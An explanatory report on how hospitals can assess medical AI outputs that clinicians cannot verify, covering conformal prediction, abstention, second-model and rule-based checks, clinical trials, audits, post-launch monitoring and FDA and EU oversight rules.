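Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time, called the coverage. For a coverage of 90%, developers could proceed as follows:

1. They take 999 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high number means that the truth surprised the model.
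3. They sort the 999 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 15%.

If a model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure and 10% of a clot in the lung, the patient's list would contain pneumonia and heart failure. A long list is a warning that the model could not narrow down the diagnosis.

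In general, developers with n past cases and an accepted miss rate of α take the number at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 past cases and a miss rate of 10%, that is the 900th number. If the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones, that patient's number is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it falls in the first 900 places 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces longer lists.

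The guarantee covers the average patient, not each kind of patient. Coverage could be 94% for four-fifths of patients and 74% for the rest, since

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%

Among 10,000 patients, the lists would omit the right answer for 480 of the 8,000 in the larger group and 520 of the 2,000 in the smaller one. A fifth of the patients would have more than half of the misses, even if the method worked as intended. The lists in the smaller group could still be short, because a model that is confidently wrong produces a short list.

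Developers can run the procedure separately for each group they know about, but small groups make the result erratic. With only 50 past cases and a 90% target, coverage for future patients could easily be from about 81% to 97%, depending on which 50 cases the developers had. Separate calibration also can't help a hidden subgroup. If the hospital starts to see different patients or buys a new scanner, the argument about rank no longer applies, and coverage can fall while the lists stay the same length.

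### When the model declines to answer

With abstention, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low and leaves the case to a person. A model that declined every case would make no errors but would be useless, so the value of abstention depends on which cases the model declines.

Suppose a model would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and declines to answer 200 of them. If it declines at random, about 80 errors remain among 800 answers, and the error rate is still 10%. If the 200 cases include 70 of the errors, only 30 remain and the error rate falls below 4%. But clinicians then have 200 more cases to handle, including 130 that the model would have answered correctly.

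In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a funded vaccine or a subsidized drug. The models could say they didn't know, and he counted those responses separately from errors. He calls a wrong answer without such a statement a "confident error".

| Model | Correct | Declined | Confident errors | Correct when it answered |
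|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.7% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 0.7% | 47.8% | 51.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick made nearly twice as many confident errors as Claude Haiku 5.5, although their accuracy differed by only about three points. Kimi K2.6 made slightly fewer confident errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, even though Luna was about 12 points more accurate. A hospital with someone to answer the declined questions could therefore reasonably prefer Kimi K2.6 to Luna. GPT-6 Astra Pro still performed best because it got more of the rules right, even though it hardly ever declined to answer.

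Some of Claude Haiku's declines may be due to the service it ran through, which was different from the others' and had settings that Epstein could not fully record. Nobody checked whether the models declined the questions they would have got wrong. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answer keys, and no one has independently reviewed them. He had to correct one key, taken from a 2017 review, because 19 models had been marked wrong for giving the rule in the current guideline.

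The models did particularly badly on questions with no firm answer. On five immunization questions where the guideline gives no directive, 82% of the answers gave one anyway.

Afrasyab tested whether models notice missing information by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A cautious reply would point out the gap, ask a question or express uncertainty. When only AI models from other companies judged each model's replies, Claude Opus 4.8 gave an overconfident answer in 8% of the conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%.

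The deletions were crude, and Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 shortened prompts he reviewed were still answerable, so a confident reply to those may have been fine. When he restricted the analysis to clinical questions that lacked important information, Opus still did best and Gemini worst.

The models' order reversed on exam questions. Afrasyab replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that such an option might be right. Opus chose a wrong answer 18% of the time and Gemini 6%, and the gap persisted in a run with 300 questions. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious in one format will be cautious in another.

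### A second AI

A hospital could run two models and treat disagreement as a warning. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each miss 5% of patients with a disease. If their errors are independent, both models miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of these patients, or 25 in 10,000. If 60% of each model's misses are shared, both models miss 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, or 300 in 10,000.

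In the second case, the models disagree on only 40% of the patients the first one misses, so the second model can reveal at most 40% of those errors. The clinic could follow up everyone either model flags, which would raise sensitivity from 95% to 97%. But it would also get both models' false alarms.

In Afrasyab's results, the models failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. By majority vote, the AI judges rated Opus overconfident on 10% of the 50 prompts, Grok on 26%, GPT-5.5 on 32% and Gemini on 34%. If these failures were independent, the chance of all four failing on a prompt would be 0.10 × 0.26 × 0.32 × 0.34, or about 0.3%, which is 0.14 prompts out of 50. All four failed on three. The numbers are small, and some prompts were harder than others, but a hospital that relied on agreement between models would face the same problem with its harder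 cases.

Epstein found a more extreme case in a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the same outdated rule, so a hospital that polled them would have seen overwhelming agreement on the wrong answer. When Epstein included the current rule in the question, all 28 got it right. Across the benchmark, 86% of the failures he could classify disappeared when he supplied the rule. For errors like these, a system that looks up the current rule would help much more than another model with the same outdated knowledge.

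A second AI can also grade the first one's reply instead of answering the question itself. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while models from other companies rated 30% of them overconfident. A hospital that used GPT-5.5 to check GPT-5.5 would have seen fewer than half as many warnings as with the other companies' models. Self-preference accounts for only part of this gap, because GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge when all models' replies were combined.

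Adding more judges didn't fully solve this. Afrasyab and two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. All four AI judges approved 31 of the 50. The stricter independent clinician rejected about eight of those 31, and the more lenient one about five. The two independent clinicians also disagreed fairly often, so some of these rejections are debatable.

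### A rule-based checker

A checker built from fixed rules doesn't have to share a language model's mistakes. Wu and colleagues at Duke University built such a checker for the pilot in which an emergency physician found potentially harmful advice in five of 30 approved outputs.

The language model attaches a structured summary to each reply, listing the type of action recommended, a confidence level and any missing information. The checker then applies 15 rules. For example, it blocks a reply if the model looked up the wrong patient's record, and it requires referral to a clinician for most kinds of advice when the listed confidence is low. Where the researchers have prepared two versions of a case, it also checks that removing information doesn't make the advice more specific. The checker returns most faulty replies to the model for up to two repairs and withholds those that still break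 a rule.

On 2,935 scenarios drawn from patient records at three hospital sites, 24.9% of the replies from Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule. With the checker, no reply that reached users broke a rule, and 98% of replies still got through. With a weaker model, Qwen 7B, the checker held back about half or more of the replies on one set of scenarios.

These violation rates measure compliance with the rules that the checker enforces, so they should be low. The physician's review, a more independent test, found potentially harmful advice in five approved outputs, a rate of 17% (confidence interval 7% to 34%). The physician rated two of the five as catastrophic. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, including a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. None of the checker's 15 rules tests whether a diagnosis follows from the symptoms.

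The physician also reviewed 20 cases in which the checker had withheld a reply, but saw only the replacement message telling the user to consult a clinician. The pilot therefore can't show whether the withheld replies were more dangerous than the approved ones, as they must be for the checker to work as a warning signal.

Several of the rules also depend on the model's own statements about its confidence and missing information. If the model doesn't detect that half of a message is missing, as happened in Afrasyab's test, it won't report the gap and the rule won't apply. The rule about patient records is much stronger because the software can compare the two identification numbers itself. Wu and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which outputs were unsafe. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above chance, and adding it to the rules brought no benefit.

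### Using these signals when nobody can check the output

A model's own scores can help on a task that clinicians can't check, as long as a better test is available for the doubtful cases. In the Russian survey, the Mayo Clinic's ECG model cleared 4,159 people, 19 of whom had weak hearts. Lowering the threshold flagged roughly 1,400 more people, including 15 of the 19. Scanning the same number of cleared people at random would have found about six. The scores therefore helped locate errors that no cardiologist could see in the tracings, but finding each extra case would take nearly 100 scans.

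The researchers could work this out only because everyone in the survey had an echocardiogram. A clinic that wants to rely on confidence scores or abstention first needs a sample of patients with known answers. The sample must include patients the model was confident about and enough patients from each important group. The clinic also needs to test a second model this way to find out how many errors the two models share. The second model is more likely to help if it uses different information, such as a blood test instead of the same ECG.

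Rule-based checkers help when people can define an error in advance and software can detect it without relying on the model. Post hoc explanations are the weakest of these signals on tasks clinicians cannot check, because the clinician still has to recognize that something is wrong.

Forecasts are harder for all of these methods. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, 20 of whom will develop sepsis, any signal the software calculates from those records will be the same for all 100. Conformal prediction with a 90% target would list both "sepsis" and "no sepsis" for every patient, which is correct but doesn't help a nurse decide whom to watch. The hospital would have to collect new information, such as the result of another blood test, or monitor all 100 patients more closely.

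## What evidence could justify relying on an output nobody can check?

A hospital that can't tell which outputs to doubt could still have good reason to act on all of them if it had evidence that patients do better on average when clinicians follow the model than when they don't. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence when they prescribe drugs.

### The comparison with drugs and laboratory tests

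Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although nobody fully understands how it works. They also can't check whether it is helping a particular patient, because a patient who stays well on lithium might have stayed well without it. They prescribe it because patients who took it in trials relapsed less often than patients who didn't. The philosopher Alex John London argues on similar grounds that doctors can rely on an accurate AI system without an explanation of its outputs. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma also argue that evidence of an algorithm's reliability can justify trusting it, even if its workings stay opaque.

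If they are right, a cardiologist who acts on an ECG model's output without seeing the signal isn't doing anything unusual. The argument seems sound against the view that doctors should never act on what they can't verify. But lithium has been tested in trials, and most medical AI hasn't. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, cites an analysis which found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based most of its authorizations of AI devices on retrospective studies at a single site.

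The comparison also depends on the hospital using the same version that researchers tested. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) summarizes a report by more than sixty experts who doubt that it does. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer may update a sepsis model weekly and a language model daily, so the version in a trial may no longer exist when the trial ends.

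This contrast between drugs and models is somewhat too sharp. Drugs also act differently in different patients, and a dose of lithium that is safe for most people can poison someone with failing kidneys. Many medical models are also fixed programs that change only when the vendor updates them. Still, models vary more than drugs do in ways that matter here. To find 60% of sepsis cases, the newer Epic model needed a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Retrained copies of the same eye-disease model behaved differently on a new camera. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the benefit can also depend on the staff. It cites fieldwork on a tool called Sepsis Watch, which worked largely because nurses pressed care teams to respond to it.

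McCradden and colleagues, who include London, keep the comparison with drugs but argue that a trial should test a model together with how it is used. A drug trial tests a molecule at a particular dose, on a particular schedule and in a particular type of patient, and outside those limits the drug may do nothing or kill. They call this combination an "intervention ensemble". For a model, it would include the threshold, the intended patients and what staff do after an alert. A hospital that adopts the model but responds to its alerts differently is therefore using an untested treatment.

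Their main example is IDx-DR, an FDA-approved system that screens adults with diabetes for eye disease. Its developers tested it against targets they had set in advance, a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%. The study measured only accuracy, so it remained a hypothesis that the system improved patients' sight or care.

Laboratory tests may be a closer comparison than drugs. A laboratory regularly runs control samples with known concentrations through its machines, so it notices when a machine drifts. A hospital could similarly run its ECG model every week on 500 stored tracings from patients who also had echocardiograms. This would reveal a change to the model by the vendor or a software fault, but not a change in the patients or a problem with new ECG machines, because the stored tracings would stay the same.

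Running an updated model on old cases can also set a maximum on how many errors the update could add, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a model with yes-or-no outputs made about 500 errors on a hospital's last 10,000 patients, estimated from its error rate in a trial. If the new version gives a different output for only 200 of those patients, both versions make the same errors on the other 9,800, so the new version's total must be between about 300 and 700. If the outputs differ for thousands of patients, the old trial is a poor guide to the new version.

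### Candidates for testing

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals should use benchmarks only to identify candidate models, never to justify deployment. They call for prospective studies, which follow patients from the moment the model runs, and for policies that reward such studies. An earlier version of the abstract made the weaker claim that benchmarks often provide very little information about readiness for deployment, whereas the later version says that benchmarks fundamentally cannot establish it.

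The stronger claim is right if it means that a high score is never enough to justify relying on an output nobody can check. Scores can still be informative, and Zhang and colleagues accept that benchmarks help developers pick promising models.

They also argue that many top-scoring models have failed at clinical tasks that seemed closely related to the benchmark, while some models with modest scores have clearly helped. Both can happen because the benefit to patients depends on how much a model improves on what clinicians would have done without it.

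The first Epic sepsis model added little to what clinicians already knew. MDedge describes a study by Kamran and colleagues that excluded cases clinicians had already recognized. Only 5% of the remaining alerts were right, and the model missed 80% of the high-risk cases. This is consistent with the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns hospitals not to expect the same accuracy before such clues exist.

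The alerts in the EAGLE trial increased diagnoses of weak hearts because doctors couldn't see the signal themselves. This happened even though doctors newly diagnosed the condition in only about a fifth of flagged patients, a rate that looks unimpressive next to most benchmark scores.

Failures like Epic's aren't rare. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* discusses a review of 65 randomized trials of AI prediction tools. Nearly 40% of the trials found no clinical benefit over standard care, although most of the tools had excellent AUCs. Some of those trials may have been too small to detect a benefit, and about 60% of the 65 did find one. A good AUC therefore seems to justify running a trial, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the trial will find a benefit.

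### Testing a model before anyone sees its outputs

Several designs give stronger evidence than a benchmark, but each has its own blind spots.

| Design | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation on past records | A threshold or calibration that doesn't suit the hospital's patients | Gaps and delays in live data, clinicians' reactions |
| Silent trial | Gaps and delays in live data, alerts that come too late | Clinicians' reactions |
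| Randomized trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, effects at other sites or of later versions |
| Monitoring after launch | Changes in the patients, the data or the model | Most errors among patients the model clears |

Local validation takes little effort because the hospital already has the records. But those records can be misleading, because staff may have corrected a wrong weight or entered a blood result hours after the model would have needed it. A silent trial avoids this by running the model on current patients' data as it arrives and hiding the outputs from the staff caring for them.

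Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 5,000 inpatients without showing doctors its alerts. Of the 200 patients who develop sepsis, the model flags 140, a sensitivity of 70%. But doctors had ordered antibiotics for 100 of those 140 before the model flagged them. The alerts could have helped at most 40 patients, or a fifth of those with sepsis.

A silent trial also keeps the model from influencing the outcomes used to judge it, because nobody treats a patient in response to a hidden alert. Doctors still treat patients they are worried about, so the results show what happens under usual care, not what would happen without care.

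Hiding the ECG model's outputs doesn't solve the problem of unexamined negatives, because most patients whom the model cleared would still have no scan. The hospital would have to offer scans to a random sample of patients as part of the trial. Keeping the outputs hidden also becomes hard to defend ethically if they keep identifying sick patients whom doctors have missed.

### A screening trial that counted missed cancers

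MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is probably the best example of how to find a model's misses when nobody can see them at the time. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, as Lund University explains, an AI model gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The model also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

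*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Because the researchers waited for missed cancers to be diagnosed, they didn't need to run more tests on thousands of women with clear mammograms.

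| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin, here 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the AI passed. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are also compatible with 18% more interval cancers, or about 32 more for every 100,000 women screened.

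The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Together with the sensitivities, they imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So screening detected roughly 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet the totals are about 420 and 355. Chance probably explains only part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding such a cancer raises the calculated sensitivity whether or not it helps the woman.

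Even so, this is strong evidence by the standards of medical AI. ICT&Health also reports an earlier result from the trial, in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A screening program like Sweden's could reasonably use this evidence to drop the second reader for low-risk mammograms, but not to drop radiologists altogether, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

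Other programs have less reason for confidence. The trial took place in one country over one screening round, less experienced radiologists might get different results, and the researchers didn't record race or ethnicity (AJMC, 2026). A subgroup with more missed cancers could therefore have gone unnoticed.

### Approval from health workers

Many hospitals judge a tool by whether clinicians like it, which is much quicker than waiting for cancers to appear. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how far hospitals can trust such approval. They worked at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients where there is no doctor.

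In each of 660 visits, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a revised version. A physician then examined and treated the same patient independently, so nobody's treatment depended on the model. The physician later rated both plans, usually without knowing which was which.

The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if no clinician had ordered them. They limited the urine tests to women and girls and the anemia tests to adults. The tests revealed cases that the health workers would have left untested, which ordinary records can't reveal.

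After 95% of visits, the workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the tests for 33%. But their plans were hardly any better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

| Share of patients | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had symptoms and a positive test | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
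| Worker ordered a test, first plan | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Worker ordered a test, revised plan | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Positive but no test ordered, first plan | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Positive but no test ordered, revised plan | 0.5% | 3.4% | 9.8% |

Anemia is the most informative condition, because the first plans missed about nine in ten patients who had it. After reading the model's comments, the workers added 27 anemia tests and found one more case. If they had picked 27 of the screened patients at random, they could have expected to find about three cases. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model helped them pick the right patients.

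For malaria, the workers dropped 30 tests that would have been negative, which is a real saving, but they also dropped one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

The workers' approval also didn't mean that they could tell good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each suggestion would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Based on their counts, the workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The physician's plan isn't always right, but workers who filtered the advice well would have shown a much larger difference.

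Expert approval depended on what the expert had seen. Academic doctors read the notes for 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen because the physicians' harm ratings were high or differed between the two plans. The academics found errors in the revised plans 16 percentage points less often than in the original plans. For the physicians who had examined the same patients, the difference was only 4 points and was not statistically significant. The academics had more training and may have been right about some of these patients, many of whom had high blood pressure, but they could judge only from the written notes.

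Raman and colleagues call this gap an outcome assumption, which here means assuming that a favorable opinion of a plan goes with better care. The study still could not measure effects on patients' health, because the model's advice never reached patients.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues let AI advice affect treatment. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without suggestions from GPT-4o and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts rated the notes written with AI as better in diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

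After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result depends on the adjustment, so it is weak evidence either way. The paper's summary describes the assistance as safe, which is too strong. According to the paper's own discussion, the trial couldn't detect rare harms, and detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

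### Late outcomes and prevented ones

MASAI and the Kenyan trial both tested models that had aged by the time the results came out. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. *Nature Medicine* accepted the Kenyan paper in June 2026, ten months after OpenAI released GPT-5. A hospital that started testing a five-year stroke prediction model today would have its first complete results in 2031, and by then it would have lost track of some patients who moved away. It could instead use an earlier sign, such as whether more patients start treatment for high blood pressure, but it would then need evidence that this increase is associated with fewer strokes.

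When clinicians prevent an event that the model predicted, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Under usual care, 300 of the flagged patients and 90 of the others would have the event. After a silent trial, the hospital shows the alerts to staff, who give every flagged patient a treatment that prevents 60% of events.

| | During the silent trial | After launch |
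|---|---|---|
| Events among 1,000 flagged patients | 300 | 120 |
| Events among 9,000 cleared patients | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the event | 30% | 12% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 77% | 57% |
| All events | 390 | 210 |

The model is as good as before, and 180 patients have avoided the event, but its measured performance has fallen sharply. If a manager switched it off for that reason, future patients like these would no longer avoid the event. Retraining could do similar harm more slowly, because a new version trained on these records without accounting for treatment would learn that such patients have a 12% risk and might stop flagging them.

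As in the earlier sepsis example, the 12% could also mean that the treatment did nothing and the flagged patients were at lower risk to begin with.

It could separate the two explanations by hiding a random half of the alerts. With 500 flagged patients in each half, it would expect about 150 events among patients whose alerts were hidden and 60 among those whose alerts staff saw. The event rate without alerts measures how accurate the model is, and the difference between the halves measures how much the alerts help. The experts whose report Handler summarizes recommend rapid randomized comparisons of this general kind, which technology companies call A/B tests.

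Hospitals can justify hiding alerts only while they don't know whether the alerts help. Once a good trial has shown a benefit, they have to rely on that trial and check that their patients, alerts and treatments still resemble those in it.

### What an audit of 300 negatives can establish

MASAI's researchers could wait for missed cancers to appear because many cause symptoms within two years. A weak heart can go unnoticed for longer, so a clinic that uses the ECG model has to search for the patients the model missed. It could pick 300 patients at random from those the model cleared and give each an echocardiogram. At $1,801 per scan, this would cost about $540,000.

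In the earlier example, the model found 240 of 300 patients with weak hearts and cleared 8,790 people, 60 of whom had the condition. Even if the audit finds no cases, by the rule of three up to 1% of the cleared patients, or about 88 people, could still have a weak heart. The model's sensitivity could then be as low as 240 out of 328, or 73%.

The audit would most likely find one to three cases. If it found two, the confidence interval for the share of cleared patients with a weak heart would run from about 0.08% to 2.4%, or 7 to 210 people. The model's sensitivity could then be anywhere between 53% and 97%. After spending half a million dollars, the clinic could not tell a model that catches nearly every case from one that misses nearly half of them.

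The audit is much better at detecting gross failures.

| Cleared patients who have the condition | Cases expected among 300 | Chance that the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.68% (60 of 8,790) | 2 | 13% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 2% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 15 | Less than one in a million |

If a software fault made the model clear patients roughly at random in a clinic where 5% of people had weak hearts, the audit would almost certainly reveal it. A clean audit is therefore good evidence that the model isn't badly broken for the average cleared patient. It is much weaker evidence about any one group. If 30 of the 300 audited patients came from a satellite clinic, the miss rate there could be nearly 10% even with a clean audit.

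The patients also have to accept the scan. Abaluck and colleagues had to exclude people who declined the extra tests from their main analysis, and recognized that this could hide missed cases. An audit using heart scans would have the same weakness if the frailest patients didn't come in for them.

A clinic can learn more from 300 scans by concentrating them where misses are most likely. Suppose 45 of the 60 missed patients are among the 1,500 whose scores fell just below the threshold. An audit of 300 patients from that group would find about nine cases, compared with two if the scans were spread evenly, and the clinic could estimate that the group contained between 21 and 84 misses. That is precise enough to help it decide whether to lower its threshold. The audit would not measure misses among the other 7,290 cleared patients, so the clinic should keep some scans for them.

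The same method works for other outputs if someone is willing to produce the right answer independently. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians who use AI scribes write their own brief version of about 1 in 20 notes before looking at the AI's. Writing first makes it easier to notice what the AI left out. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need 300 working days to collect 300 comparisons, but ten such clinicians could collect them in six weeks.

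For a forecast, the hospital would have to follow the 300 patients until the outcome is known, and it might as well follow everyone.

### After launch

An audit describes one version of a model during one period. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that an unmodified model can start to behave differently when the patients, devices, coding systems or clinical practices around it change. It recommends tracking the model's ranking of patients, its calibration, its results in subgroups, missing data and how often people override it.

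Some of these measures work well even for outputs that nobody can check. For example, a sudden rise in missing blood results is a warning even if nobody knows the right answers. Overrides are less useful when clinicians can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. Calibration and subgroup results depend on outcomes, so they come late and are distorted when care prevents a predicted event.

Few hospitals seem to do even the easier parts. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. In the report that Handler describes, Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, claims that no American health system can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use. That is probably an exaggeration, since the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues measured how the Epic model performed on their own patients. But they measured it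 once, for a research paper, which is easier than measuring it every year.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Clinicians had helped develop and test nearly all the tools, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing them after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live.

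That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A hospital may have had a monitoring committee that the researchers didn't mention, and with only 12 studies, up to about a fifth of such deployments could have formal oversight even if these 12 were a random sample. But tools described in studies have probably had more attention than most, so if none of these projects described who would watch the model after launch, a buyer shouldn't assume that anyone is watching an ordinary commercial product. The buyer should ask the vendor and the hospital's managers for the name of the person responsible.

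## Should a clinician remain the safeguard?

If nobody monitors a model after launch, the clinician who reads its outputs is the last safeguard. American and European rules both give that clinician a formal role, but neither requires that the clinician be able to tell whether an output is right.

### The FDA's test

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 American law, exempts some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's rules for devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's final guidance from January, explains how the FDA applies the exemption. To qualify, software must not analyze medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and lab results, and support a professional's decision without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional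 independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show what is missing from the patient's data. In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. But the doctor can't see which facts from the record the program used, whether the test cases resemble the clinic's own patients, or which variables led to the recommendation.

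The FDA also holds that nobody can independently review a time-critical recommendation, because automation bias gets worse when there is no time to consider other information. It therefore treats a sepsis alert as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

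Software for tasks that clinicians cannot check may or may not count as a medical device. The ECG model that detects weak hearts is a device because it analyzes a signal, whether or not anyone can check its output. But FDA oversight doesn't guarantee strong evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Of these devices, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies that were done were randomized trials.

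Software that makes long-range forecasts can avoid the FDA's device rules. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. It doesn't intend to enforce the rules for such software if the doctor can review the basis for the prediction, but it would if the same software predicted events in the next 24 hours.

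Reviewing the basis for a prediction can expose some faults, but it can't show whether one patient's predicted risk is right. A forecast can therefore pass the FDA's test and still be among the hardest outputs to check. The test also concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do. The guidance says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it doesn't call for them to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

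### The European duty

The FDA considers whether clinicians can review software's output when deciding which software not to regulate. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, the ones it regulates most strictly. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this category includes the vast majority of AI medical devices, because an outside body has to assess them before sale.

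The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organizations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

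None of this applies to medical devices yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in other listed fields. The EU set these later dates this year in the Digital Omnibus amendments. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a pending revision of the medical device laws that would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

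Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen", but it does not require someone to verify each output. It requires two people to verify a result separately only for some systems that identify people from biometric data. A hospital using an ECG model that relies on a signal no cardiologist can see could therefore probably comply by tracking the model's error rate and being ready to switch it off.

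*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, also says staff should recognize unreliable outputs, for instance when a diagnostic tool gives an unexpected result. That is sensible advice for a tool that measures something the doctor can see, but it would be poor advice for the ECG model, which is useful because it flags patients whose tracings look normal. A doctor who treated every surprising alert as unreliable would lose the model's main benefit.

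The provision on automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between companies that provide AI and organizations that deploy it. Providers have to enable awareness of the bias, but the physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had 20 hours of training in AI and still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

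### Does review protect patients or move the blame?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that clinician review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without ensuring safety. In their example, a specialist examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist follows the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. A specialist who overrules it has to document the decision and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

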